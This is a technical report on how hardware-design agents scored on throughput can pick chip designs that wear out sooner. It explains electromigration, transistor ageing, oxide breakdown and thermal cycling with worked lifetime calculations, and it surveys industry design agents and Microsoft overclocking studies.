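# When reinforcement-learning agents design hardware for throughput at the cost of lifetime and reliability

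## How a design agent works, and what a throughput score leaves out

A design agent is a program that proposes hardware designs, receives a score for each and changes its proposals to raise the score. Engineers often score chips on throughput, the useful work a chip does per unit of time, measured for example in operations or inferences per second. A simulator can estimate throughput in minutes or hours. Estimating how many years the chip will last is harder, and many scores leave it out. This matters because some ways of making a chip faster also speed up wear, the gradual physical damage from use that changes how a component behaves and eventually makes it fail.

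Suppose an agent is choosing between two designs for an AI accelerator, a chip that specialises in the arithmetic of neural networks. Design A performs 100 trillion operations per second. Design B has the same circuits but a faster clock and a slightly higher supply voltage, and it performs 105 trillion. B also draws more current through the same power wires, and a few of them now carry nearly as much as the manufacturer permits. High current moves metal atoms along a wire, an effect called electromigration, which can break the wire or cause a short circuit. In this example, the buyer needs seven years of service but runs the chip hotter than the manufacturer assumed when setting the current limit, so B's weakest wires start to fail in the fourth year. The agent is working correctly but still keeps B, because its score measures throughput and not how long the wires last.

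### From code to silicon

A digital chip begins as a list of functions and performance goals. Engineers turn the list into code, written in a hardware description language such as Verilog, that specifies what the circuit does in each clock cycle. This level of description is called register-transfer level (RTL). Synthesis software translates the code into a network of logic gates. Placement then gives every gate and memory block a position on the silicon, and routing draws the metal wires between them. The design must then pass sign-off, the final set of checks before manufacture. Handing the finished layout to the factory is called tape-out.

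Chip designers constantly have to return to earlier steps. 虎嗅网's *RSI 的新闭环* (2026), a Chinese overview of AI in chip design, says that writing the code and verifying it against the specification takes 12 to 14 months of a roughly two-year project. It adds that a version that looks better after synthesis is often no better after placement and routing, and that feedback from the later steps can take days.

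When an agent needs thousands of trials, engineers cannot wait days for each, so they usually score its designs on estimates from the first steps. But wear depends on the width of each wire, the current through it and where heat collects, which only the last steps determine. While the design is still code, it has no wires, so any figure for their lifetime is a guess.

### State, action and reward

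Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. At each step, the program observes a state and takes an action. It receives numerical rewards, and training makes the actions that led to high reward more likely. In a placement task, the state is the partly filled chip, and the action is to put the next block at a chosen spot. The reward comes after the last block is placed and might be the estimated speed of the finished layout.

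The program's rule for choosing actions is its policy, written $\pi$. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward,

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t r_t\right],$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$. A quantity that never enters $r_t$ and has no effect on it cannot change $J$. If the reward is speed alone, two layouts of equal speed tie, even if one lasts ten times as long as the other. Make the short-lived layout one per cent faster and it wins.

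Yu, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Hardware Design as Repository-Level Code Evolution*, wrote the loop out in these terms for a system at NVIDIA called HORIZON, in which a language model edits hardware code. The state is a snapshot of the code repository together with the logs of earlier attempts. The action is a proposed change plus the tool calls that produced it. An evaluator compiles and simulates the result, and HORIZON commits the change only if it meets an acceptance condition. The reward can be a list:

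$$r_t = [\Delta\text{pass},\ \Delta\text{coverage},\ \Delta\text{QoR},\ -\text{tokens},\ -\text{time}]$$

The entries are the change in tests passed, the change in how much of the design the tests exercise, the change in quality of results after synthesis (QoR), and the model usage and time required. No entry measures wear. An entry counts only when the evaluator supplies a number for it, and the experiments did not include QoR, which was left for later work.

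HORIZON's overall pass rate rose from 47.8% after the first iteration to 100% by the end, excluding one task with a faulty specification. On tasks that involved completing partly written code, it rose from 3.2% to 100% over 82 iterations. These results concern logical correctness and are no evidence about wear, but they show how thoroughly such a loop can optimise the score it is given. Yu and colleagues call their benchmarks "controlled proxies" for a much broader engineering problem. In this report, a proxy is a quantity that engineers measure and optimise in place of what they want.

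### Trained policies, black-box optimisers and language-model agents

HORIZON uses the terms of reinforcement learning, but it never updates its language model's weights. Therefore, only some of the programs that optimize a score in chip design are reinforcement-learning agents.

A trained policy is a neural network whose weights change in response to reward. A black-box optimiser, such as Bayesian optimisation or evolutionary search, chooses the next settings for the design flow using only the record of earlier settings and their scores. A language-model agent reads the reports of the design tools, edits code or scripts and runs the tools again, keeping what it has learned in its logs and context. A survey, *The Dawn of Agentic EDA* (2025), distinguishes more broadly between solvers that a neural network assists and agents that orchestrate a workflow (EDA, electronic design automation, is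 the industry's name for chip-design software). Companies mix these approaches. Synopsys (2026), a large EDA vendor, says its products started with reinforcement learning, added generative AI and then moved to teams of agents.

All of these programs are open to proxy over-optimisation, which is optimising a proxy past the point where further gains in it reduce what the designers want. This happens because each program tries many candidates and favours those with the best scores, whether through a weight update, a statistical model of past trials or a simple accept-or-reject rule. If a fast, fragile design is among the candidates, it survives. A language model has at least been trained on text about electromigration and might mention it unprompted. But *Beacon* (2026), which applies language-model agents to accelerator design, observes that existing agents rely mainly on feedback from compilation,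 simulation, rule checks or people. An agent gets measurements of wear only if one of these sources provides them.

*LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation* (2026) reports a case in which a short test gave a misleading score. Agents added prediction circuits to a processor core. In a ten-iteration test, the new core needed fewer clock cycles than the old one, but over 8,000 iterations it needed 9.98% more. The change saved 2.62% of cycles up to iteration 237, after which one of the core's predictors entered a state it could not leave and the core stayed slow. The agents rejected the modified core after two independent runs on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. They later traced the fault and repaired it. The FPGA made long tests practical because it finished a standard benchmark in 24.5 minutes, compared with 3.91 hours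 in simulation.

The fault was in the logic, so the case is evidence about misleading proxies but not about physical damage. Wear also starts to cause harm after the test has ended, and waiting for it to appear is much harder. Engineers can speed up the damage by heating and overdriving sample chips, but those chips can't be made until the agent has finished the design.

### Lifetime and reliability

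The lifetime of a chip is a length of time, $T$, from first use to failure, and it varies from one copy of the chip to the next. Reliability is a probability. Babu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Extending Silicon Lifetime*, define it as the likelihood that a circuit carries out its functions over a defined lifespan under specific conditions of environment and use. Those conditions make up the mission profile, the workload, voltage and temperature history that a product must survive. The reliability function gives the share of chips still working at time $t$:

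$$R(t) = P(T > t) = 1 - F(t),$$

where $F(t)$ is the share that has failed by then. The area under $R(t)$ is the mean time to failure, or MTTF, the average time a chip runs before it fails.

Manufacturers also quote failures in time (FIT), the number of failures expected per billion device-hours. The usual conversion is $\text{FIT} = 10^9/\text{MTTF}$, with MTTF in hours. *Metrics for Lifetime Reliability* (Ramachandran, Adve and colleagues, 2006) calls an MTTF of 20 years a typical target for processor designers. That is 175,200 hours, or about 5,700 FIT. The unit is popular partly because failure rates can be added. If a chip fails as soon as any one of its parts fails, its total rate is the sum of the rates for every failure mechanism in every part.

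Both the conversion and the sum assume that the failure rate stays constant over the chip's life, but wear makes it rise. Engineers draw the usual pattern as a bathtub curve. The rate is high at first, as chips with manufacturing defects fail. It then stays low and flat for years, when failures are mostly random, and climbs again as the remaining chips wear out. A design that puts too much current through its wires makes this final climb start earlier, possibly within the service life, the period for which the hardware has to work. A failure rate measured during the flat period can't be used to predict when the climb will start.

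Chips with the same mean time to failure (MTTF) can differ widely in how many fail early. Ramachandran and colleagues simulated two product lines, each with an MTTF of 20 years. After five years, about 3% of one line and about 13% of the other had failed. (With a constant failure rate and the same MTTF, the figure would be 22%.) They argue for measuring $t_n$ instead, the time by which $n$ per cent of the chips have failed, because buyers and warranty departments care about early failures. The choice of measure also affects the design. For one simulated program, raising MTTF by a factor of 1.4 required slowing the processor by at least a factor of 1.4, but a slowdown of 1.25 would have given the same improvement in $t_n$. In other cases, designs chosen for their MTTF missed the $t_n$ target. Adding MTTF to an agent's score therefore helps only up to a point, because MTTF is itself a proxy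 for reliability.

A chip can also become unreliable long before it stops working. Ageing transistors switch more slowly, and ageing wires gain resistance. A processor with a 2 GHz clock allows each signal 500 picoseconds to arrive. If the slowest path takes 470 picoseconds when the chip is new, an 8% slowdown brings it to about 508, and the circuit sometimes stores the old value instead of the new one. The machine still starts and runs programs, but it occasionally returns a wrong result. Babu and colleagues distinguish wear from soft errors, in which radiation flips a stored bit without shortening the chip's life, but a user who sees one wrong answer cannot tell which caused it.

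How much this matters depends on the product. Babu and colleagues give a typical lifespan of over 15 years for cars, where heat and heavy use speed up ageing. They consider lifetime less critical in consumer electronics. When a large AI model is being trained, one failed processor can force the whole job to restart.

### Design agents in industry at the end of 2026

Design agents now work on commercial chips. Synopsys (2026) wrote on 26 July that customers were evaluating its agents and that it planned to make them available in the second half of the year. Synopsys (2026) describes a version for verification in which an orchestrator agent breaks a goal into parts and directs specialised agents and tools in a closed loop. AMD has used two further workflows, one of which cut debugging cycle time by up to 40% in initial results, according to Synopsys (2026). By late November the product line,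 AgentEngineer, spanned verification, implementation, analog design, manufacturing and simulation, with checkpoints that customers can configure, according to Design & Reuse's *Inside Synopsys’ AgentEngineer*. The survey *Agentic Electronic Design Automation* (2026) lists Synopsys's agents alongside those of its competitors Cadence and Siemens.

The most prominent chip developed with AI is Jalapeño, an accelerator for running language models that OpenAI designed with the chipmaker Broadcom. OpenAI (2026) says that initial design to tape-out took nine months and that its own models sped up parts of the design and optimisation. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), who visited the laboratory, count about 16 months from the first hiring. OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) adds that AI helped optimise the arithmetic circuits, which let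 the team fit more computing performance onto the chip.

OpenAI reports response times and work per unit of power, which at peak throughput was 1.5 to 1.9 times that of the comparison systems. At the Hot Chips conference, ServeTheHome reported, OpenAI framed the whole design around the time to the last token of an answer and tokens per joule. Neither measures lifetime. Optimizing for tokens per joule does offer some incidental protection, because energy per operation rises steeply with voltage, which discourages raising the voltage to gain speed. But one overloaded wire would hardly change the score. OpenAI rates the chip at 700 watts and measured no more than 550 in sustained use on the workloads it tested. The chip therefore does not appear to be at the edge of its limits, although the power of the whole package does not show the current in any single wire. 虎嗅网 notes that the final sign-off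 went through standard design tools.

OpenAI's models have also rewritten circuits that other companies had already optimised. On 18 November OpenAI published an account of its work with AMD. 快科技's *AI造芯真能成！一年的活5个月干完* (2026) reports gains of up to 14% in PPA (power, performance and area, the three usual measures of a chip design's quality) on circuits of AMD's flagship graphics processor, with about a year of optimisation work done in under five months. AMD has used some of the changes in a design that recently went to the factory. OpenAI did not break the 14% down into its three parts, so the gain in speed alone could be much smaller. Synopsys tools confirmed that the rewritten circuits behave as before, but this check compares only their logic, and circuits with the same logic can load their wires very differently.

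Synopsys (2026) and OpenAI announced a multi-year agreement on 30 September to develop GPT-Synopsys. According to 虎嗅网, the planned model would operate Synopsys's tools directly, interpret their output and keep revising a design towards targets such as PPA.

Babu and colleagues found in 2025 that ageing, unlike power, performance and area (PPA), is "still not fully integrated into conventional design automation tools". Many teams check for wear at sign-off, but an agent that takes its score from the tools' routine reports will find PPA figures there far more consistently than lifetime estimates.

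The industry accounts show that agents shape real hardware and mostly target speed, power and area. None of the company announcements, press reports or surveys named above describes agent-designed hardware that wore out early in use. The lack of such reports is weak evidence of durability so far, because wear usually takes years to appear and OpenAI was still qualifying Jalapeño for production in August, with deployment planned to begin by the end of the year. For now, the evidence for concern is indirect and comes from the measured physics of wear, chip-layout studies in which a quick estimate disagreed with the finished result, and experiments in which optimisers exploited errors in a simulator.

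## How higher throughput wears hardware out

A chip does more work per second when its clock runs faster, when more of its circuits are busy at once, or when designers fit more circuits into the same area. Any of these changes can raise the current in the wires, the electric field inside the transistors or the temperature of the silicon, each of which speeds up wear. Engineers have measured these effects for decades. In the processor studies that apply these measurements, people chose the clock speeds and voltages, so the studies link speed to wear but don't show whether a design agent would pick the same settings.

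### Current, electric field and heat

A busy digital chip spends much of its power charging and discharging the small capacitances of its wires and transistors as signals switch between 0 and 1. This switching power is

$$P = s\,C\,V^2 f,$$

where $s$ is the share of the capacitance that switches in each clock cycle, $C$ is the total capacitance, $V$ is the supply voltage and $f$ is the clock frequency. Higher utilisation raises $s$. Denser packing puts more capacitance into each square millimetre. A faster clock raises $f$ and often $V$ as well, because signals have less time to arrive and transistors switch faster at a higher voltage. If the voltage has to rise in step with the frequency, power grows with the cube of the frequency, and a 10% faster clock takes 33% more power.

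The same quantities set the current in a wire. Srinivasan, Adve and colleagues (2003), in *RAMP*, a lifetime model that IBM and the University of Illinois built for processor designers, relate them by

$$J = \frac{C_w V}{W H}\, f\, p.$$

Here $J$ is the current density, the current divided by the wire's cross-sectional area. $C_w$, $W$ and $H$ are the wire's capacitance, width and thickness, and $p$ is the probability that the wire switches in a given cycle. A faster clock, a higher voltage, a higher switching probability and the narrower wires that let designers pack circuits closely all raise $J$.

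Voltage also acts on the transistors directly. A thin insulating layer, the gate oxide, separates a transistor's control terminal (the gate) from the channel that carries the current. The electric field across this layer is the voltage divided by the layer's thickness. One volt across two nanometres makes a field of 5 million volts per centimetre, which is at the lower end of the range where, according to Babu and colleagues, chemical bonds in the oxide start to break.

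Nearly all the power becomes heat. In 2021, Jalili, Manousakis and colleagues measured a thermal resistance of about 0.2 °C per watt in air-cooled server processors at Microsoft (*Cost-Efficient Overclocking in Immersion-Cooled Datacenters*), so every extra 10 watts warms such a chip by about 2 °C. This causes some further warming, because a hotter transistor leaks more current even when it is off, and the leakage produces more heat.

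Heat speeds up wear because most wear consists of atoms moving or bonds breaking, and both happen more often when the atoms have more thermal energy. The usual description is the Arrhenius relationship, in which lifetime is proportional to $e^{E_a/kT}$, where $E_a$ is the activation energy in electronvolts (eV), the energy barrier the damaging reaction must overcome, $k$ is Boltzmann's constant, $8.62 \times 10^{-5}$ eV per kelvin, and $T$ is the absolute temperature in kelvin. With an activation energy of 0.9 eV, warming a part from 85 °C to 95 °C makes it wear a little more than twice as fast.

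### Electromigration in the wires

Electromigration happens because moving electrons knock metal atoms along in the direction of their own flow. A break starts as a void where more atoms leave than arrive, and a short circuit starts as a bulge where they pile up. Black's equation gives the mean time to failure:

$$\text{MTTF} = A\,J^{-n}\,e^{E_a/kT}.$$

$A$ is a constant that depends on the material and the wire's cross-section, $J$ is the current density, and $n$ measures how strongly current shortens the wire's life. $E_a$, $k$ and $T$ have the same meanings as before. For copper, Babu and colleagues give values of 1 to 2 for $n$ and 0.8 to 1.2 eV for $E_a$.

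An illustrative calculation shows how quickly the two factors multiply. Suppose that $n = 2$ and $E_a = 0.9$ eV, and that a design agent makes the clock 20% faster at the same voltage. Current density then rises by 20%. Suppose also that the wire warms from 85 °C to 100 °C, or from 358 to 373 kelvin. The ratio of the new lifetime to the old one is

$$1.2^{-2} \times \exp\left[\frac{0.9}{8.62\times10^{-5}}\left(\frac{1}{373}-\frac{1}{358}\right)\right] \approx 0.69 \times 0.31 \approx 0.21.$$

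A wire that would have lasted ten years on average now lasts about two, for at most 20% more throughput. Most of the loss comes from the heat, since the wire would still last 6.9 years if the temperature had stayed at 85 °C.

The result does not depend much on the constants. Taking $n = 1.1$, the value that Srinivasan and colleagues use for copper, gives 2.5 years, and varying $E_a$ across its whole range for copper gives 1.5 to 2.4 years. The assumed 15-degree rise matters more. A 205-watt processor would need about 41 more watts to run its clock 20% faster at the same voltage. With the thermal resistance measured at Microsoft, it would warm by about 9 degrees, and the wire would last 3.4 years. A 15-degree rise would also require either a higher voltage or a local hot spot, such as several busy blocks that an agent has placed side by side.

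Current is more likely to damage power wires than signal wires because it always flows the same way in a power wire. In a signal wire it flows back and forth, which lowers its average density. Very short wires can avoid this damage entirely if their current density stays below a critical value. Srinivasan and colleagues leave this value out of their working formula because typical current densities are nearly a hundred times higher.

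Metal atoms also move under mechanical stress, which arises because the materials in a chip expand by different amounts when they warm up. This effect is called stress migration. The metal is free of stress at the temperature at which the factory deposited it, which Srinivasan and colleagues set at 500 kelvin (227 °C). A hotter chip is closer to that temperature, so its wires are under less stress, but their atoms move more easily, which shortens the lifetime more than the lower stress extends it. By their formula, with an exponent of 2.5 for the stress and an activation energy of 0.9 eV, going from 85 °C to 100 °C cuts the lifetime to about 41% of its former value.

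### Transistors that slow down

Two kinds of wear are behind the gradual slowing of transistors with age. In bias temperature instability (BTI), a voltage on the gate traps electric charge in the gate oxide and creates defects where the oxide meets the silicon. The trapped charge raises the threshold voltage, the gate voltage at which the transistor turns on. At the same supply voltage, the transistor then carries less current and switches more slowly. Some of the shift disappears once the gate voltage goes away. Babu and colleagues give the shift under constant stress as

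$$\Delta V_{th} = B\,V_G^{\,\Gamma}\,e^{-E_a/kT}\,t^{\,m},$$

where $\Delta V_{th}$ is the change in threshold voltage, $B$ is a constant of the manufacturing process, $V_G$ is the gate voltage, $\Gamma$ expresses how strongly voltage speeds up the damage and $t$ is the time under stress. The time exponent $m$ is about 0.17 in recent models.

Because the exponent is so small, the damage builds quickly at first and then slows. The shift after ten years is only about 1.5 times the shift after one year. This slow growth makes lifetime very sensitive to small increases in stress. Suppose a circuit can tolerate a certain shift before it misses its timing, and a higher voltage makes the shift 10% larger at every moment. Solving the formula for $t$ gives a new lifetime of $1.1^{-1/0.17}$, or about 57%, of the original.

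A faster clock worsens BTI indirectly, through the voltage it needs and the heat it produces, as clock frequency itself is not in the formula. The shift also depends on how much of the time the gate is under stress. Stress for half the time causes about 78% of the shift that constant stress would.

Hot carrier injection depends more directly on activity. Electrons crossing the channel pick up energy from the electric field along it, and a few gain enough to enter the gate oxide or damage its boundary. In a logic circuit, current flows through the channel mainly while the transistor is switching, so a faster clock packs more damaging moments into each hour. Babu and colleagues report this model of the shift:

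$$\Delta V_{th} = C_h\,L^{-h}\,(V_{GS}-V_{th0})^{1-h}\;e^{\alpha_1 E_{ox}}\;e^{-\alpha_2/E_{lat}}\;e^{-E_a/kT}\;t^{\,h}.$$

$C_h$, $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ are constants of the technology, and $L$ is the channel length. $V_{GS}$ is the gate voltage, and $V_{th0}$ is the threshold voltage of the new transistor. $E_{ox}$ is the field across the oxide, $E_{lat}$ is the field along the channel, and $t$ is the time under stress. The exponent $h$ lies between 0.3 and 0.7, so ten times as much stress multiplies the shift by between two and five. Unlike BTI, hot carrier damage keeps accumulating at a substantial rate for years. Shorter channels and higher voltages make transistors faster but also increase this damage.

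Electronic Design's *Aging-Aware Dynamic Frequency Management for Modern FinFET FPGAs* (2026) gives the example of a design on an FPGA, a reconfigurable chip, that ageing slows from 720 MHz to 500 MHz over five years. Its official rating is 450 MHz throughout, which allows for the worst combination of age and temperature. A design agent scored on measurements of a fresh device would get credit for 720 MHz, although the circuit can't keep that speed.

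### Breakdown of the gate oxide

If defects keep forming in the gate oxide, they eventually line up into a path that conducts current. At first the path leaks a little and slows the transistor. The leakage heats the oxide around the path, which creates more defects and widens the path, until the oxide fails completely and the gate no longer controls the transistor. Engineers call this time-dependent dielectric breakdown.

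Babu and colleagues describe four competing models of the time this takes. One has lifetime fall exponentially with the field, one ties it to the inverse of the field, one to the square root of the field, and one to a power of the voltage. Each suits a different kind or thickness of insulator. For thin oxides, the IBM and Illinois group used a power of the voltage, fitted to measurements made at IBM. Wu, Lee and colleagues, in *Mitigating Lifetime Underestimation*, write it as

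$$\text{MTTF} \propto \left(\frac{1}{V}\right)^{a-bT} \exp\left(\frac{X + Y/T + ZT}{kT}\right),$$

where $V$ is the supply voltage and $a$, $b$, $X$, $Y$ and $Z$ are constants that come from fitting the data. The exponent on the voltage is large, and that is the important part. If it were 40, a voltage increase of just 5% would cut the lifetime to a seventh. Of all the ways to gain speed, raising the voltage is therefore the one that oxide breakdown punishes most.

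### Damage from heating and cooling

The chip's package suffers from changes in temperature. Silicon, solder and circuit board expand by different amounts, so each time the chip warms up and cools down, it strains the solder joints and deepens small cracks. The Coffin–Manson equation gives the number of cycles to failure:

$$N_f = C_0\,(\Delta T)^{-q},$$

where $\Delta T$ is the size of the temperature swing, $C_0$ is a constant of the material and $q$ is an exponent found by experiment. Srinivasan, Adve and colleagues (2003), in *The Case for Microarchitectural Awareness of Lifetime Reliability*, use 2.35 for the package. If a chip cools to 25 °C whenever it is off, raising its working temperature from 85 °C to 100 °C widens the swing from 60 to 75 degrees, and the package survives about 59% as many cycles.

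The formula covers large temperature swings that happen a few times a day, such as those caused by switching a machine on and off. Chips also go through small swings several times a second as their workload changes. The IBM and Illinois group left these out because nobody had validated a model of them. Swings of ordinary size do little harm to the silicon and the wires. Damaging them takes a swing of more than 140 degrees.

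### From single parts to a whole chip

A chip has many parts that can fail in several ways, and a buyer wants one figure for all of them. RAMP, the IBM and Illinois model, divides a processor into structures such as the branch predictor and the instruction window. A simulator supplies each structure's temperature, voltage and activity, from which RAMP calculates a failure rate for each mechanism. It then adds up the rates:

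$$\lambda_{\text{chip}} = \sum_i \sum_j \lambda_{ij}, \qquad \text{MTTF} = \frac{1}{\lambda_{\text{chip}}},$$

where $\lambda_{ij}$ is the failure rate of structure $i$ from mechanism $j$. RAMP covers electromigration, stress migration, oxide breakdown and thermal cycling of the package. BTI and hot carrier injection were left for later, although its modular design makes them easy to add.

In the 2003 case study by Srinivasan and colleagues, each of the four mechanisms starts with a failure rate of 1,000 FIT, for a total of 4,000 FIT and an MTTF of nearly 30 years. If the illustrative 20% faster clock warms the whole chip from 85 °C to 100 °C, electromigration would rise from 1,000 to about 4,700 FIT, stress migration to 2,400 and thermal cycling to 1,700. Heat also speeds up oxide breakdown, but even if that stayed at 1,000 FIT, the total would reach 9,800 FIT and the MTTF would fall to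 less than 12 years.

The sum assumes that failure rates are constant, which Srinivasan and colleagues call "clearly inaccurate" for parts that wear out. They accepted the error because constant rates are easy to combine, and they warn that RAMP can compare designs by mean time to failure but can't predict when failures will occur.

Wu and colleagues use a two-component example to show how large the error can be. One component has an MTTF of 4 years from electromigration and 8 from thermal cycling, and the other has 8 and 16. Adding the failure rates gives the pair an MTTF of 1.78 years, less than half the shortest of the four. If each mechanism caused failure close to its average time, the pair would last about 4 years. In practice, lifetimes vary, and a mechanism with a longer average sometimes causes the first failure. Wu and colleagues therefore draw a million random lifetimes for each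 mechanism, take the earliest failure in each draw and average the results. For an Alpha 21264 processor, this gives an MTTF of 5.1 years, compared with 2.3 from adding the rates.

The mechanisms affect one another, which explains some of the difference. A leaking gate oxide lowers the voltage on the gate, which slows BTI. In a simulated chain of six logic gates at 100 °C, BTI alone used up a 10% timing allowance in 4.8 years, but BTI and oxide wear together took 9.2 years. At 125 °C, these times fell to 2.6 and 4.4 years.

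A pessimistic lifetime formula can lead a design agent to rank candidates in the wrong order, even if its estimates are good enough for a human designer who wants to err on the safe side. Suppose one design has a single weak part with an MTTF of 5 years, and another has ten parts with an MTTF of 50 years each. If failure rates are constant, they can be summed, which gives both designs an MTTF of 5 years. But with the spread of lifetimes that Wu and colleagues assume, and with parts that fail independently, the first of the ten parts fails after roughly 20 years on average. An agent that maximised the MTTF calculated from summed rates would have no reason to prefer the second design, although it lasts longer.

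### What Microsoft found when it overclocked servers

A Microsoft study examined how running cloud servers beyond their rated speed affects their lifetime. Jalili and colleagues built tanks that hold the servers in a non-conducting liquid, which boils on the hot chips and carries the heat away. On one processor, a 23% faster clock needed 0.98 volts instead of 0.90 and raised power from 205 to 305 watts. (The formula for switching power gives 299 watts, close to the reported figure.) They then entered these conditions into a large chip manufacturer's lifetime model, which covers electromigration, oxide breakdown and thermal cycling.

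| Cooling | Clock | Voltage | Highest chip temperature | Projected lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air | Normal | 0.90 V | 85 °C | 5 years |
| Air | 23% faster | 0.98 V | 101 °C | Under 1 year |
| Liquid boiling at 50 °C | Normal | 0.90 V | 66 °C | Over 10 years |
| Liquid boiling at 50 °C | 23% faster | 0.98 V | 74 °C | 4 years |
| Liquid boiling at 34 °C | Normal | 0.90 V | 51 °C | Over 10 years |
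| Liquid boiling at 34 °C | 23% faster | 0.98 V | 60 °C | 5 years |

In air, the overclocked chip loses more than four-fifths of its life, so it would finish less than a quarter of the work that a chip at normal speed does in five years. In the cooler liquid, the overclocked chip lasts as long as an air-cooled chip at normal speed, although it could last more than ten years in the same tank if it ran at normal speed. The liquid also narrows the temperature swings. An air-cooled chip goes from 20 °C to 85 °C, while a chip at normal speed in the warmer liquid goes from 50 °C to about 65 °C.

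These lifetimes are projections from a model that the manufacturer had checked against accelerated tests. Microsoft did not run servers until they wore out, but it did run two systems under very aggressive overclocking for six months. One logged no memory errors, and the other logged 56 in the processor's cache, all of which the hardware corrected. The servers were stable with a 23% faster clock but crashed when the team pushed voltage and frequency too far. A server could run stably for six months and still wear out within a year, and a throughput test that lasts an afternoon would reveal even less about its lifetime.

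*Overclocking in Immersion-Cooled Datacenters* (Misra, Manousakis and colleagues, 2022) reports gains in useful work of 10% to 25%, with the most coming from faster processor cores. Overclocking the memory or the last-level cache often raised power use considerably for little or no benefit. A program that mostly waits for memory gains almost nothing from a faster core, but the core still wears. Throughput barely changes with clock speed in such cases, so an agent scored on throughput has no reason to turn the clock back down.

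*SmartOClock* (Stojkovic, Misra and colleagues, 2024), a later paper from Microsoft, examines how long a server can be overclocked, since few servers are busy all day. It uses a model of a 7-nanometre processor from the chipmaker TSMC that tracks oxide wear. Manufacturers set speeds and voltages on the assumption that a chip is in use nearly 100% of the time. Under a conservative estimate of how Microsoft uses its servers, a processor ages by only 2.5 years in five years of service, which leaves 2.5 years of wear available for overclocking. Overclocking half the time, without regard to wear, ages the chip by five years in less than one year.

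Over five days of one production workload that peaks around midday, the same model estimated that the processor would age by less than two days without overclocking and by more than ten with constant overclocking. A policy that tracked ageing could overclock 25% of the time and keep ageing within five days. The calculation assumed that the processor stays just as busy when it runs faster, which overstates the wear if the work finishes sooner.

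Das, Misra and Bansal (2024) likewise list accelerated wear among the risks of indiscriminate overclocking, and propose a system that forecasts demand to decide when to overclock. In all of this work, the extra throughput is worth having only at certain hours. A design agent that scores each candidate on its peak speed doesn't account for when that speed is needed, and would score a chip that can run fast only briefly the same as one that can run fast for years.

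### Memory that wears with every write

Some AI accelerators wear out mainly because of how often they write data to memory. Resistive memory (ReRAM) stores a value as the electrical conductance of a cell. If the cells hold a neural network's weights and the inputs arrive as voltages, the currents through the cells add up to the products the network needs. Doing this arithmetic in memory saves time and energy. But each write physically changes the cell, which typically sticks at one value after about a million to a billion writes.

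If a cell can take $N$ writes, each inference (one run of the network) writes it $w$ times, and the accelerator performs $r$ inferences per second, the cell lasts

$$t = \frac{N}{w\,r}$$

seconds. Here the trade between speed and life is direct. Doubling the throughput while $w$ stays the same halves the lifetime in years, even if the chip gets no hotter. A cell good for 2.5 billion writes that receives 100 per second lasts about 290 days.

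Small accelerators have to rewrite their cells often because a large network does not fit into them all at once. They load one layer's weights, compute, and overwrite them with a later layer's, repeating this for every inference. In *Hamun*, Sabri, Riera and González (2025) simulated such an accelerator, whose cells endure 2.5 billion writes on average. Their baseline design stops working when its first cell fails. Their Hamun design takes faulty cells out of use, spreads writes evenly, tolerates faults that barely affect the network's answers, and processes several inputs before replacing the weights.

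Together these measures made the accelerator last 13.2 times as long, averaged over three networks, but that was still only about a year at 25% utilisation. This implies that the baseline would last roughly four weeks at the same utilisation, and that Hamun would last about three months if it ran all the time. Sabri and colleagues count the accelerator as working until it has lost 40% of its peak throughput, so a buyer who needs full speed would have to replace it sooner.

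Processing inputs in batches accounts for a factor of 2.6 of the gain. Each set of weights serves many inferences before the accelerator overwrites it, which lowers $w$ and avoids some of the delay of rewriting. An agent seeking higher throughput could well find batching, which would incidentally extend the chip's life. It could also raise throughput in ways that shorten the chip's life, for example by adding faster write circuits so that the accelerator can rewrite the cells more often. However, batching needs on-chip memory for the intermediate results, and it does not help with the parts of a language model's attention layers that multiply two freshly computed matrices, since those values change with every input.

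### Faster chips that last just as long

Batching is one of several ways to gain throughput without shortening life. The best known is to use more units and run each more slowly. Suppose a designer replaces one arithmetic unit with two copies, each at 60% of the original clock, and the slower clock allows 80% of the original voltage. Together they do 20% more work. Switching power falls to $2 \times 0.6 \times 0.8^2 = 0.77$ of the original, and the current density in each signal wire falls to $0.6 \times 0.8 = 0.48$ of the original. By Black's equation with $n = 2$, each wire lasts 4.3 times as long, before any benefit from lower temperature. The pair has twice as many wires that can fail, but even if their failure rates are added, which is pessimistic, it lasts more than twice as long as the original unit.

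The method uses more chip area and only helps if the work can be split. Neural networks split well because most of their arithmetic is independent multiplications.

Srinivasan and colleagues found support for this approach in simulation. They compared two ways to keep a 4 GHz processor within its failure-rate target. One was to switch off some of its arithmetic units and shrink its instruction window, and the other was to lower its voltage and frequency. The second gave up to 30% more performance on the program they show in detail. When both could be used, the best choice was usually to keep the whole processor switched on and run it at a lower voltage. Small cuts in voltage lowered the temperature sharply and reduced oxide breakdown even more.

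The same simulations show that designers often leave speed unused. When the group set the limits for 405 kelvin (132 °C), the hottest conditions any of their nine programs reached, the processor could run each program 11% to 19% faster and still meet its lifetime target. The extra speed shortens the processor's life, but not below the target. With limits set for 335 kelvin, an audio decoder had to slow down by 32%. The group also found that a lifetime target and a simple temperature cap could not replace each other. At some settings, a chip that stayed below its temperature cap still wore out too fast, so giving a design agent a temperature limit does not guarantee that its chip will last as long as required.

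Reordering the arithmetic can also reduce the errors that aging causes, though it doesn't slow the aging itself. *The Quest for Reliable AI Accelerators* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that rearranges a network's weights so that the running total in each calculation changes sign less often. Sign changes tend to activate the slowest paths in the circuit, which are the first to miss their timing as transistors age. The method cut timing errors by an average factor of 4.9, or 7.8 when it also grouped similar outputs together, without changing the results of the calculation.

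Li and colleagues also report gains from a tool that calculates how much each transistor ages under a given program, instead of adding a flat 15% to every delay for ageing and 5% for manufacturing variation. For a neural-network benchmark at 0.8 volts, the highest safe clock speed rose from 868 to 936 MHz. The extra speed is safe only if the chip keeps running the kind of program the tool analysed, since a different kind would age different transistors.

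Whether an agent harms the hardware depends on which design choices it controls and how each one affects its score. Raising the voltage and clock is a quick way to increase throughput, but it is also the most damaging. If the engineers fix both and let the agent change only the order of the calculations, it can't overdrive the chip this way, though it can still keep some wires and memory cells much busier than others. Including power in the score favours slow parallel units over a single fast one, but including area as well penalises the second unit. With enough weight on area, the agent will choose the single fast unit, which wears out sooner, and measurements of power, performance and area won't show this.

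## When a trade-off becomes proxy over-optimisation

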